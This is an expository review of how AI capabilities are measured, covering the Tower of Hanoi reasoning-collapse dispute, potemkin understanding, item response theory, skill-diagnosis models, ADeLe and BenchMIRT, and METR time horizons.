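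Chance can produce large apparent losses if an evaluator selects tasks or wordings based on the results. Suppose an evaluator runs system B once, keeps the 60 or so tasks it solved, and rewords only those. B will solve about 36 of them. It would also have solved about 36 if retested in the old wording, so the new wording did not cause the loss of 24. Reporting only the worst wording has a similar effect. If a system has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 tasks in any wording, and an evaluator tries 20 wordings once each, the lowest of the 20 scores will typically be about 72 or 73.

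Even when the evaluator has avoided all these mistakes, the result shows only that the system lacks a competence general enough to cover both versions of the task. It may still have a narrower one. C solves 30 tasks in both wordings, so some of its ability carries over from one wording to the other.

Scattered failures on reworded items do at least show that success on the original wording is weaker evidence of competence than it seemed. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have learned a general method or a shortcut that suits the benchmark's style, and that any model with the general method would score 90%. If only one shortcut in ten were good enough to score 90%, that score should raise the evaluator's confidence in the general method from 50% to 91%. If perturbation tests on similar models suggest that eight shortcuts in ten are good enough, the same score should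 raise it only to 56%. The evaluator can learn more by testing this model on reworded items, where the general method and the shortcut would give different results.

### The dispute over long puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) presents a widely debated version of the argument. It tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks along the way. The solver may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The model had to list every move, and a single illegal move made the whole solution wrong.

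In all four puzzles, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models also wrote out less reasoning than on smaller puzzles, although they were well below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models do not develop general problem-solving abilities for planning tasks.

Adding a disk to the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the length of the answer, so it is not a meaning-preserving perturbation. But the same short rule solves the puzzle at every size, so a model that can solve it with five disks but fails with eight seems not to have grasped the rule.

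In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) replied that the experiments were at fault. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, but Shojaee and colleagues limited output to 64,000. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". However, eight disks take only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen accepts that most models collapsed well before reaching the limit. He explains these earlier collapses by saying that models misjudge how much room they have and cut their answers short.

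The output-limit explanation does not fit the errors. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move on eight disks typically came around move 40 of 255, and an answer that merely stops early contains no wrong move. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the explanation directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. They ran only ten trials per size, but output limits can't be the main cause of failures at around eight disks.

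Lawsen was also right about River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. With a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the original study counted models as failing those cases. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped them, and point out that the models they tested already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across in a four-person boat, so a long solution is not always an obstacle. The model struggled mainly with four or five pairs in a three-person boat, where very few sequences of crossings work.

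Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Nearly all the programs were correct, though Lawsen acknowledges running too few trials for firm statistics. This is good evidence that the models knew the method, but weaker evidence that they could have discovered it, since textbook programs for the puzzle are very likely in their training data, as Shojaee and colleagues note.

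#### Knowing the method and carrying it out

Shojaee and colleagues then gave models the algorithm in the prompt, so that they only had to follow it. The models still collapsed at about the same size. The researchers thought this suggested an even deeper weakness in following logical steps. But it also counts against the idea that the models failed because they didn't know the method, since the instructions should then have helped.

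In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But when models had to answer without written working, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors after 15 turns. Sinha and colleagues argue that researchers should not mistake such failures of execution for an inability to reason.

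The suddenness of a collapse is also weak evidence about its cause. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and found that accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond some size. They had predicted that a model following a real algorithm would get worse gradually, while one relying on rough rules of thumb would collapse abruptly, and so took the abrupt falls as a sign of brittle rules of thumb. But their paper also gives a formula that undermines this prediction. If each move is right with probability p, the chance of a perfect solution is p raised to the number of moves. With p fixed at 99.9%, the results would be:

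| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 94% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

This imaginary solver follows the right algorithm throughout and makes one slip in a thousand moves, yet its accuracy collapses as the puzzle grows.

Real models do not make errors at a constant rate, however. If they did, and the first error typically came around move 40, about four in ten solutions for five disks would also fail, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that puzzle almost every time. The same model often got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. Something about the larger puzzles made errors more likely from early on. Sinha and colleagues found that planting mistakes in a model's earlier answers led it to make more mistakes later, although this effect disappeared in models that reasoned before answering.

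Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an account in which errors are not independent. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to pick out the earlier pieces of text that matter for the next one. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that this selection is always slightly off, that the inaccuracies add up as the task gets longer, and that the model produces a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold. From this they derive a formula for accuracy:

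accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here c is the length of the task, r is a noise rate, and q is roughly the number of different directions in which the output can go wrong. Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). If r is also 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200.

The formula was compared with results from three models on eight tasks, using about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, the prompts supplied a simple rule for choosing each move and numbered the disks in random order so that memorized solutions would not work. Accuracy still collapsed, following the predicted curve. This shows that a collapse can occur without any change in the method a model is using, but it doesn't prove that attention is the cause, because the formula has two adjustable parameters for each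 model and task.

Not every error is clerical. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long chains of reasoning, separates errors in choosing a move from errors in updating the position afterward. In that study, o4-mini's errors on the Tower of Hanoi came mainly from choosing the wrong move. Its errors on Checker Jumping, in which red and blue counters swap places, came mainly from updating the board, especially where it contained long rows of identical counters. Choosing the wrong move may still be a slip in applying a known rule, but it could also mean that the model has lost track of the rule.

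Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed how much can depend on the arrangement of the work. They solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, just over a million moves, by giving each move to a separate call of a model. The system sampled answers for each move until one led every other by k votes. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with this probability:

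pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p at 99% and k at 4, the vote goes wrong about once in 96 million moves. Fairly small models without special reasoning training were enough for the task. The researchers divided the task into steps themselves, so the result shows that models can carry out the steps but doesn't show that one model could organize them. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether this counts as reasoning.

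Newer models do much better on some long tasks. In the running-total test, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one turn, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports error rates of about 1% for GPT-5-mini and a reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2, even on the largest problems tested. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), however, frontier models still collapsed on unfamiliar problems with many steps. Accuracy at great depth was about 1% without tools and 88% when a model could write and run code.

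The puzzle failures are good evidence that the models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a few hundred dependent steps without tools, which matters to anyone who needs them to do so. The failures give little reason to think the models did not know how the Tower of Hanoi works.

### Potemkin understanding

A model can also succeed at one task and fail at another that seems to need the same knowledge. GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the word did not fit the rhyme. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that no human would give this combination of answers. They call the pattern potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of the Potemkin legend.

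The theory starts from why exams work for people. A haiku exam can't ask about every possible poem, but it doesn't have to, because people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will make the same mistake every time.

An interpretation of a concept is a function that labels every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. A keystone set is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer all correctly only by holding the correct interpretation. Suppose people only ever believed that a haiku has a 5-7-5 pattern, a 5-8-5 pattern or any three lines. The question "Is this 5-8-5 poem a haiku?" would be a keystone set on its own, since only people with the correct belief would answer no. But a model might have learned an interpretation that no person holds, such as 5-7-5 except in poems about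 snow. It would pass the test but misclassify some poems about snow.

The keystone test is valid for models if they can misunderstand a concept only in the ways that people do. Mancoridis and colleagues point out that benchmarks borrowed from human exams rely on this assumption. A high score on such an exam still predicts high scores on similar questions, but it may not predict success at the other tasks that people use exam results to judge.

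#### Defining a concept and using it

To test the assumption, Mancoridis and colleagues treated a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked the models to use the concepts they had defined correctly by deciding whether something was an example, producing an example that met certain constraints, or editing a text so that it became an example or stopped being one.

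The potemkin rate is the share of these later questions that a model gets wrong. For classification, where guessing would be right half the time, the researchers doubled the share so that a rate of 1 means the model did no better than chance.

| Task | Average potemkin rate | Range across models | Average share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | 0.47 to 0.66 | about 28% |
| Generate | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.62 | 40% |
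| Edit | 0.40 | 0.29 to 0.52 | 40% |

The researchers also tested whether the models were consistent. In the incoherence test, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judged whether it was an example. Another procedure was meant to give a lower bound on potemkins in general. After answering an MMLU question correctly, a model wrote five related questions, answered them, and graded its answers. It also wrote slightly wrong answers and graded those. In one case, a model correctly wrote that two people were third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but then marked this answer wrong.

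The published scores for both tests are also doubled. The table shows the original disagreement rates for five of the nine models and for all nine together.

| Model | Disagrees about its own examples | Misgrades its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 30.5% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| o3-mini | 1.5% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 4.5% | 43% |
| All nine models | 11% | 31% |

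Mancoridis and colleagues call the second measure a lower bound because every disagreement implies at least one mistake, in either the answer or the grading, and the measure misses wrong answers that the model marks right. This reasoning supports a bound of 31%, not the published 0.62. It also assumes that every mistake is about the concept, but a model that understands kinship could still lose track of a generation while grading or solving a puzzle.

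"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" concludes that models' grasp of concepts is often incoherent, not just mistaken. That conclusion fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 much better than DeepSeek-R1, which got about 24% of the classification questions wrong but disagreed with itself on only 2% of the examples it had generated. DeepSeek-R1 may have had a stable interpretation that differed from the graders', or it may have generated examples that were easy to classify. The models also rank very differently on classification error and self-disagreement, so the two measures probably don't reflect a single underlying defect.

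#### Whether a definition is a keystone

One objection is that people memorize definitions too. Many students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium but can't find one in a simple game. If so, a definition is not a keystone even for people, and a model that can define a concept but not use it does not have potemkin understanding in the paper's own sense. Like the student, it has learned part of the subject. Mancoridis and colleagues do not prove that any set of questions is sufficient to show understanding, and doing so would seem to require a list of every misunderstanding that people might have.

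They anticipate part of this objection. In a supplementary analysis, they required a model to classify several examples correctly as well as give the definition, then tested it on ten more questions about using the concept. This longer keystone improved the results only modestly. But answering all ten questions correctly is a strict standard. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

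The tasks might also be hard for people. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, but they do not report a human error rate. Experts could also reasonably disagree about some tasks, such as some of the 40 Reddit posts that behavioral scientists labeled for psychological bias, which came from a forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates may be much lower today.

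The objections weaken the claim that these failures are uniquely inhuman, but the gap between defining a concept and using it was still large in every model tested. A correct definition is poor evidence that a model of that generation could apply the concept, so evaluators who need to know whether it can should test it directly.

### Evidence from inside models

A model that follows one general procedure and a model that applies many narrow rules can give the same answers to every item on a test. Researchers can sometimes tell them apart by examining the internal activity that produces the answers.

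In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules that each favor certain answers. One neuron, for example, favors results between 4 and 6 and results that match the pattern 005. Such rules can be accurate when combined. If one rule favored answers from 290 to 299 and another favored answers ending in 4, they would pick out 294 as the sum of 226 and 68 without carrying a digit.

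A bag of rules will fail wherever too few rules apply, which could produce scattered errors on problems that look no harder than the rest. A general procedure that is prone to slips should instead fail more often as problems get longer. Raju and Netrapalli found signs of both in one model. On ordinary addition, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro varied erratically with the length of the numbers and did not fit their formula. When the prompt made it work through the digits by a fixed method, its accuracy did fit. They suspect that the model normally uses different methods for different lengths. If so, its erratic results show only that it did not use a general method by default, not that it was unable to follow one.

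In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Beckmann and Queloz propose three tiers of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding when it has an internal feature that connects the different ways one thing can appear. It understands the state of the world when it links such features into facts and tracks changes. It has principled understanding when a compact mechanism replaces a store of separate facts. Beckmann and Queloz think models show some of each, but often run several different mechanisms side by side, which sets them apart from people. On this view, a model can have a narrow rule in one part and a general mechanism in another.

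Internal evidence can therefore support or undermine a particular explanation of a failure, and may help predict where the next one will occur. But findings about how one model does short sums do not necessarily apply to a newer model that writes out its working, because the written steps can implement a procedure that no single pass through the model contains. Internal evidence also cannot settle how general a mechanism must be before it counts as understanding. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", the dismissal of a model's strategy as not competent merely because it differs from how people do the task. A bag of rules that covered every case anyone cared about would be hard to fault for that difference alone, though one with gaps can be faulted for giving wrong answers.

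### Comparing models with people

The weakened premise about competent systems needs a standard for "rarely", and human performance is the natural candidate. If competent adults changed their answers to 5% of questions after harmless rewording, it would be hard to call a model incompetent for doing the same. Neither *The Illusion of Thinking* nor the potemkin study reports how often people fail the same tasks. Many people who know the rule for the Tower of Hanoi would surely make a mistake while writing out 255 moves.

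In *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), Millière describes a double standard in tests of grammar. Researchers may expect near-perfect accuracy from a model before crediting it with humanlike competence, yet dismiss people's mistakes as performance errors. Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation", judging nonhumans against an inflated idea of what humans can do. Millière suggests two ways to be consistent. If some of a model's errors have causes unrelated to grammar, researchers can discount them as they discount people's. If people's competence is closer to their performance than linguists usually assume, people's errors should count too, with people and models tested under matched conditions.

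Conditions are matched only if instructions, examples, practice, time and marking are comparable. Otherwise, an evaluator can easily miss a secondary factor that makes a competent model fail, a mistake Millière and Rathkopf call auxiliary oversight. Output limits were one such factor in the largest puzzles. In rhyme and syllable tasks, another may be that a model receives text as tokens and never hears the words. An evaluator should test for such factors rather than assume them. Asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time was a fair test of the output limit, and the failures continued.

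Matching the test conditions for people and models also has limits. As in comparisons between models, identical conditions are not necessarily fair, and it is unclear whether a model's written working corresponds to a person's thoughts or to their scratch paper. The result also depends on which people take part. A model might beat undergraduates at game theory and lose to economists, and neither comparison alone would show whether it understands the subject.

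Equal error rates can also hide different patterns of error, which is the most defensible part of the potemkin argument. A teacher who sees a student's mistake can often guess what else the student will get wrong, but this may not be possible with a model that makes the same number of mistakes. Sinha and colleagues also note that people usually get better at a task as they repeat it, whereas the models they tested without written reasoning got worse. A comparison of people and models should therefore look at which items each fails and whether one failure helps predict the next, as well as how many items each fails.

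For many practical decisions, the comparison with humans doesn't matter. If a model makes too many mistakes with a company's orders, it doesn't help the company that people would have failed equally often in an experiment.

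## Measuring which skills and difficulties a system has mastered

Whether one failure helps predict the next depends on what the failed items have in common. They may all be difficult, or they may all need a skill that the system lacks. Accuracy can't distinguish these cases, but the pattern of right and wrong answers often can. Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental abilities, use statistical models to estimate latent ability from these patterns. Latent ability can't be observed directly. AI evaluators increasingly use the same models.

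### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory places test-takers and items on a single scale. In a common version, the chance that a system gets an item right is:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, which determines how sharply success depends on ability. A system whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. If the discrimination is 1, a system succeeds 73% of the time when its ability is one unit above the difficulty and 27% when it is one unit below. If the discrimination is 3, those figures are 95% and 5%. A wrong answer key can bring an item's discrimination near zero, so that strong and weak systems do about equally well on it.

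An evaluator estimates difficulty and discrimination by giving the same items to many systems. The resulting ability scale is arbitrary, and evaluators often set the group's average ability to zero. An ability of 1 therefore means that a system is above that group's average, but doesn't show that it can do any particular task.

Two systems with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items of difficulty 0, half with a discrimination of 2 and half with a discrimination of 0.5. System E solves 40 of the high-discrimination items and 20 of the others, while system F solves 20 of the high-discrimination items and 40 of the others. Both score 60, but the ability estimate weights each right answer by the item's discrimination, which gives E a total of 90 and F a total of 60. The best-fitting abilities are 0.57 for E and −0.05 for F. On a new high-discrimination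 item of the same difficulty, the model predicts a 76% chance of success for E and 48% for F.

If every item had the same discrimination, E and F would receive the same estimate. So would any two systems with equal totals on the same items, even if one had solved the 60 easiest and the other the 60 hardest. The ability estimate alone therefore doesn't show which items a system can solve. An evaluator also has to check how well the model fits. In this example, the model predicts that F will solve 49% of the low-discrimination items, but F solved 80%. A mismatch that large suggests that F's results depend on more than one ability.

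Ability estimates can also differ between two tests on which a system has the same accuracy. Jo and Wilson found that a small Qwen model was as accurate at spotting sarcasm as at deciding whether words belonged to a category, but it received a lower ability estimate for sarcasm because those questions were easier.

### Skills, slips and guesses

Cognitive diagnosis models describe a system by the skills it has and lacks, because a single ability score can't show that a system is good at one thing and bad at another. Each model includes a table of the skills that each item needs. In the simplest version, a system that has every skill an item needs still gets the item wrong with a small probability, called the slip rate. A system that lacks any of those skills gets the item right with another probability, called the guess rate.

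In a hypothetical 100-item benchmark, 40 items need only skill 1, 40 need only skill 2, and 20 need both. The slip rate is 0.1 and the guess rate is 0.2. The table shows how many items each kind of system should get right on average.

| Skills the system has | 40 items needing skill 1 | 40 items needing skill 2 | 20 items needing both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill 1 only | 36 | 8 | 4 | 48 |
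| Skill 2 only | 8 | 36 | 4 | 48 |
| Both | 36 | 36 | 18 | 90 |
| Neither | 8 | 8 | 4 | 20 |

The first two systems have the same expected score, but a user whose work needs only skill 1 would get 90% accuracy from one and 20% from the other.

A few items can be enough to tell whether a system has a skill. A right answer on a skill 1 item is 4.5 times as likely from a system that has the skill, and a wrong answer is 8 times as likely from one that lacks it. If an evaluator starts with a 50% probability that the system has the skill, and it gets four out of five such items right, the probability rises to 98%. With slip and guess rates of 0.4, the same answers would raise it only to 77%.

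In another version of the model, any one of the listed skills is enough to solve an item, as when a student can solve a geometry problem by either algebra or drawing. A system with only skill 1 would then solve about 18 of the 20 mixed items instead of 4, so its results on those items indicate which version is right.

### Competing theories of capability

Jo and Wilson argue that these models are rival theories of what capability is, and that evaluators should say which one they assume and why. They describe five:

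- Classical test theory equates capability with average performance.
- Item response theory treats it as a latent ability.
- Cognitive diagnosis models treat it as a set of mastered skills.
- Bayesian network models also use skills, but link them, so that evidence about one skill changes the estimates of others.
- Response-time models also consider how quickly someone answers. Because an AI system's speed depends heavily on hardware and server load, Jo and Wilson suggest using the amount of computation instead, such as the number of reasoning tokens.

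These theories usually treat any departure from the predicted result as random. As an AI system's errors often depend on wording, Jo and Wilson add to the first four theories the same wording term that they add to classical test theory. For item response theory with equal discriminations, the result on item i becomes:

φᵢ = σ(θ − bᵢ) + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ

Here σ is the logistic curve, and the last two terms are again the phrasing shift and random noise. As before, the shifts must average to zero across a question's natural phrasings. Otherwise, an evaluator can't distinguish a less able system from one that the benchmark's style doesn't suit.

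Jo and Wilson's experiments suggest that a benchmark's own wording is often unrepresentative of the natural ways to phrase its questions. They gave seven small open models eight tasks, such as finding rhymes and judging causes, and compared 20 answers to each original question with 20 answers spread across reworded versions. Average accuracy on a task differed by up to 15 percentage points between the two sets. The original wording helped some models and hurt others, and on the causal task, rewording reversed the ranking of two Qwen models and that of two Gemma models. The differences were generally smaller for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, reaching about 8 points on a film recommendation task.

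Jo and Wilson then applied four of the theories to the seven small models. Averaging and item response theory mostly ranked the models alike, but item response theory separated them better and needed fewer questions. The two skill-based theories gave different results for social reasoning. The cognitive diagnosis model attributed poor film recommendations entirely to poor social reasoning. The Bayesian network included world knowledge as another possible cause and attributed much of the poor performance to it, so it gave the same models markedly higher scores for social reasoning.

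### Rating items by their demands

Evaluators can also rate what each item requires before any system attempts it. Zhou and colleagues developed the best-known method of this kind, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes the work as a collaboration between Microsoft, Princeton University and the Universitat Politècnica de València, published in *Nature*. Version 1.0 contains 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, with each item rated on 18 scales, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*.

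A language model assigns the ratings by following written rubrics. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes an item's ratings as a profile of the knowledge and thinking that a fully competent solver would need. For example, a medical question might require a lot of specialist knowledge and little reasoning, while a logic puzzle might require the reverse.

Test makers can use the ratings to check whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests. For example, a reasoning benchmark whose items mostly require obscure facts is a test of knowledge. Evaluators can also compare a system's successes and failures with the demands of each item to infer the system's ability profile, then use that profile to predict its results on new items.

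Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 15 language models. According to their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, it predicted results on individual items better than strong "black-box" predictors, which do not use the demand ratings. Its advantage was greatest on new tasks and benchmarks, where better predictions are most useful because users rarely need predictions about items that evaluators have already tested.

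*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić et al., 2026) applies the same approach to jobs. It compares a profile to knowing that an athlete can clear two meters in the high jump, which lets one predict the result at any height. An 85% success rate on past attempts predicts little unless one also knows how high the bars were.

Their 18 capabilities cover memory, control of attention and behavior, understanding of objects and space, and social communication. Rubrics rate each item's demand on each capability from 0 (not needed) to 5. Most adults could meet a level 1 demand, but only a small minority could meet level 5. Prunty and colleagues first checked that their method could recover the known profiles of simulated agents, then profiled six AI systems. The simulation shows that the estimates are sound for agents that behave as the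 method assumes, but real systems may not behave that way.

Rating every workplace task in the same way would have been impractical, so the researchers asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important each capability was for their work. A suitability score then shows how strong a system is in the capabilities that matter most for an activity. The researchers point out that the score doesn't show whether the system is good enough. Suppose the score were a weighted average, and a job depended 90% on memory and 10% on spatial understanding. A system at level 5 in memory and level 1 in spatial understanding would score 4.6 out of 5, but it would fail if an essential step needed spatial understanding at level 3. The researchers recommend using the scores to choose what to pilot rather than as a substitute for pilots.

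The systems' performance varied more across capabilities than across model families, and the workplace activities relied on a common core of capabilities. If systems have similar strengths and jobs require similar capabilities, the scores may not vary much, which would make them less useful for choosing between systems.

### Finding abilities in the results

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, infers abilities from test results instead of listing them in advance. It analyzes the results of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, using a version of item response theory that models several abilities at once. Six of the benchmarks were meant to measure general reasoning and ten to measure safety. The analysis did not use this information, but it produced two main dimensions that matched general reasoning and safety, and each repeat of the analysis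 produced them again.

The table shows how strongly scores on five of the benchmarks correlated with each dimension, ignoring the direction of the correlation.

| Benchmark | What it tests | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge and reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones | 0.46 | 0.53 |
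| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Lacking dangerous knowledge | 0.89 | 0.21 |

Most of the benchmarks measured roughly what their makers intended, but BBQ scores were closely related to reasoning ability and hardly at all to safety. One BBQ question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a ride, and a model can get it wrong by losing track of who is who. A low score may therefore reflect poor reading more than prejudice. Models that reasoned better did worse on WMDP, which counts knowledge of dangerous subjects as a failure.

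Ai2 also used BenchMIRT to predict whether a model would get a question right, without using the model's answer to that question. BenchMIRT was correct 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a simpler method that assumed the model would do about as well on each question as on the benchmark overall. This is a useful improvement, but it reduces errors by only about 30%. A benchmark's ordinary average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models on held-out questions, so BenchMIRT's extra detail helps mainly with predicting results on individual questions.

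### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take on tasks that an AI system completes half the time. METR hires skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, which mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs each AI system several times on every task and fits a curve:

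P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the system's 50% horizon, and the slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the formula from item response theory with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. The main difference is that the slope describes the AI system, whereas its counterpart in item response theory, discrimination, describes the item.

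A user who needs more than 50% reliability has to look at shorter tasks. Suppose the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the odds) fall by 0.6 each time a task's length doubles. The log-odds are 0 at a 50% success rate. At 80%, the odds are 4 to 1, so the log-odds are 1.39. Going from 50% to 80% therefore means halving the task's length 1.39/0.6, or about 2.3, times, which makes the 80% horizon about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

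| Success rate | Horizon compared with the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | the same | 10 hours |
| 80% | 5 times shorter | 2 hours |
| 90% | 13 times shorter | 47 minutes |
| 99% | about 200 times shorter | 3 minutes |

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that in METR's evaluation, GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, or about 5.5 times shorter. METR does not publish 99% horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring them would take many more tasks, including very short ones that are hard to design and time, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

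METR also corrects several common misreadings. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long a system can work alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon also does not cover everything a person can do in two hours, because the tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. The people METR times have little context, like a new hire, so an experienced employee might need much less time for the same work.

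A two-hour horizon could mean that a system always completes half of all two-hour tasks, like system A, or that it completes each one half the time, like system B. METR found that GPT-5 was between the two. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The longest horizons are very uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, the highest at the time. METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Because Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks, few failures remained to show where its ability ended. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16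 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

METR has since added harder tasks. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on these judgment tasks than on coding. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

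### Failing easy items and passing hard ones

Critics of these methods can object that AI systems often fail easy items and pass hard ones. The logistic curve allows for only a few such failures. For example, a system with a 10-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 per doubling should complete one-minute tasks 99.6% of the time, so even a 5% failure rate on them would not fit the curve.

Failures on short tasks can raise a model's estimated 50% horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the new record was strictly better. The original failures had made the curve slope more gently, which kept it above 50% up to longer task lengths. The same change nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

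One solution is to allow for slips, as cognitive diagnosis models do. METR tried multiplying every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that success is never certain. It also tried giving all AI systems the same slope, which predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the alternatives. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. These differences are large, but smaller than the uncertainty from having only about 230 tasks.

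Another reply is that an item may be easy in one respect and hard in another. In the two-skill example, a system with only skill 2 will fail the simplest skill 1 items and pass difficult skill 2 items, so its failures on simple items are not erratic. But an analyst who is free to add a skill for every puzzling failure can explain any pattern. The explanation is credible only if the added skill helps predict results on new items, as ADeLe's ratings do.

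### Who chooses the skills

The skills an analyst chooses to list can determine the diagnosis, as they did for social reasoning in Jo and Wilson's experiment. A benchmark's name doesn't reliably show which skills belong on the list. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) identified the parts of a model that seemed most important for each of ten abilities, disabled them one ability at a time, and measured how far benchmark scores fell. In Llama 3.1 8B, scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, depended more on recalling knowledge and understanding relationships in a text than on quantitative reasoning. This evidence is only suggestive, because the disabled parts may also have served other purposes.

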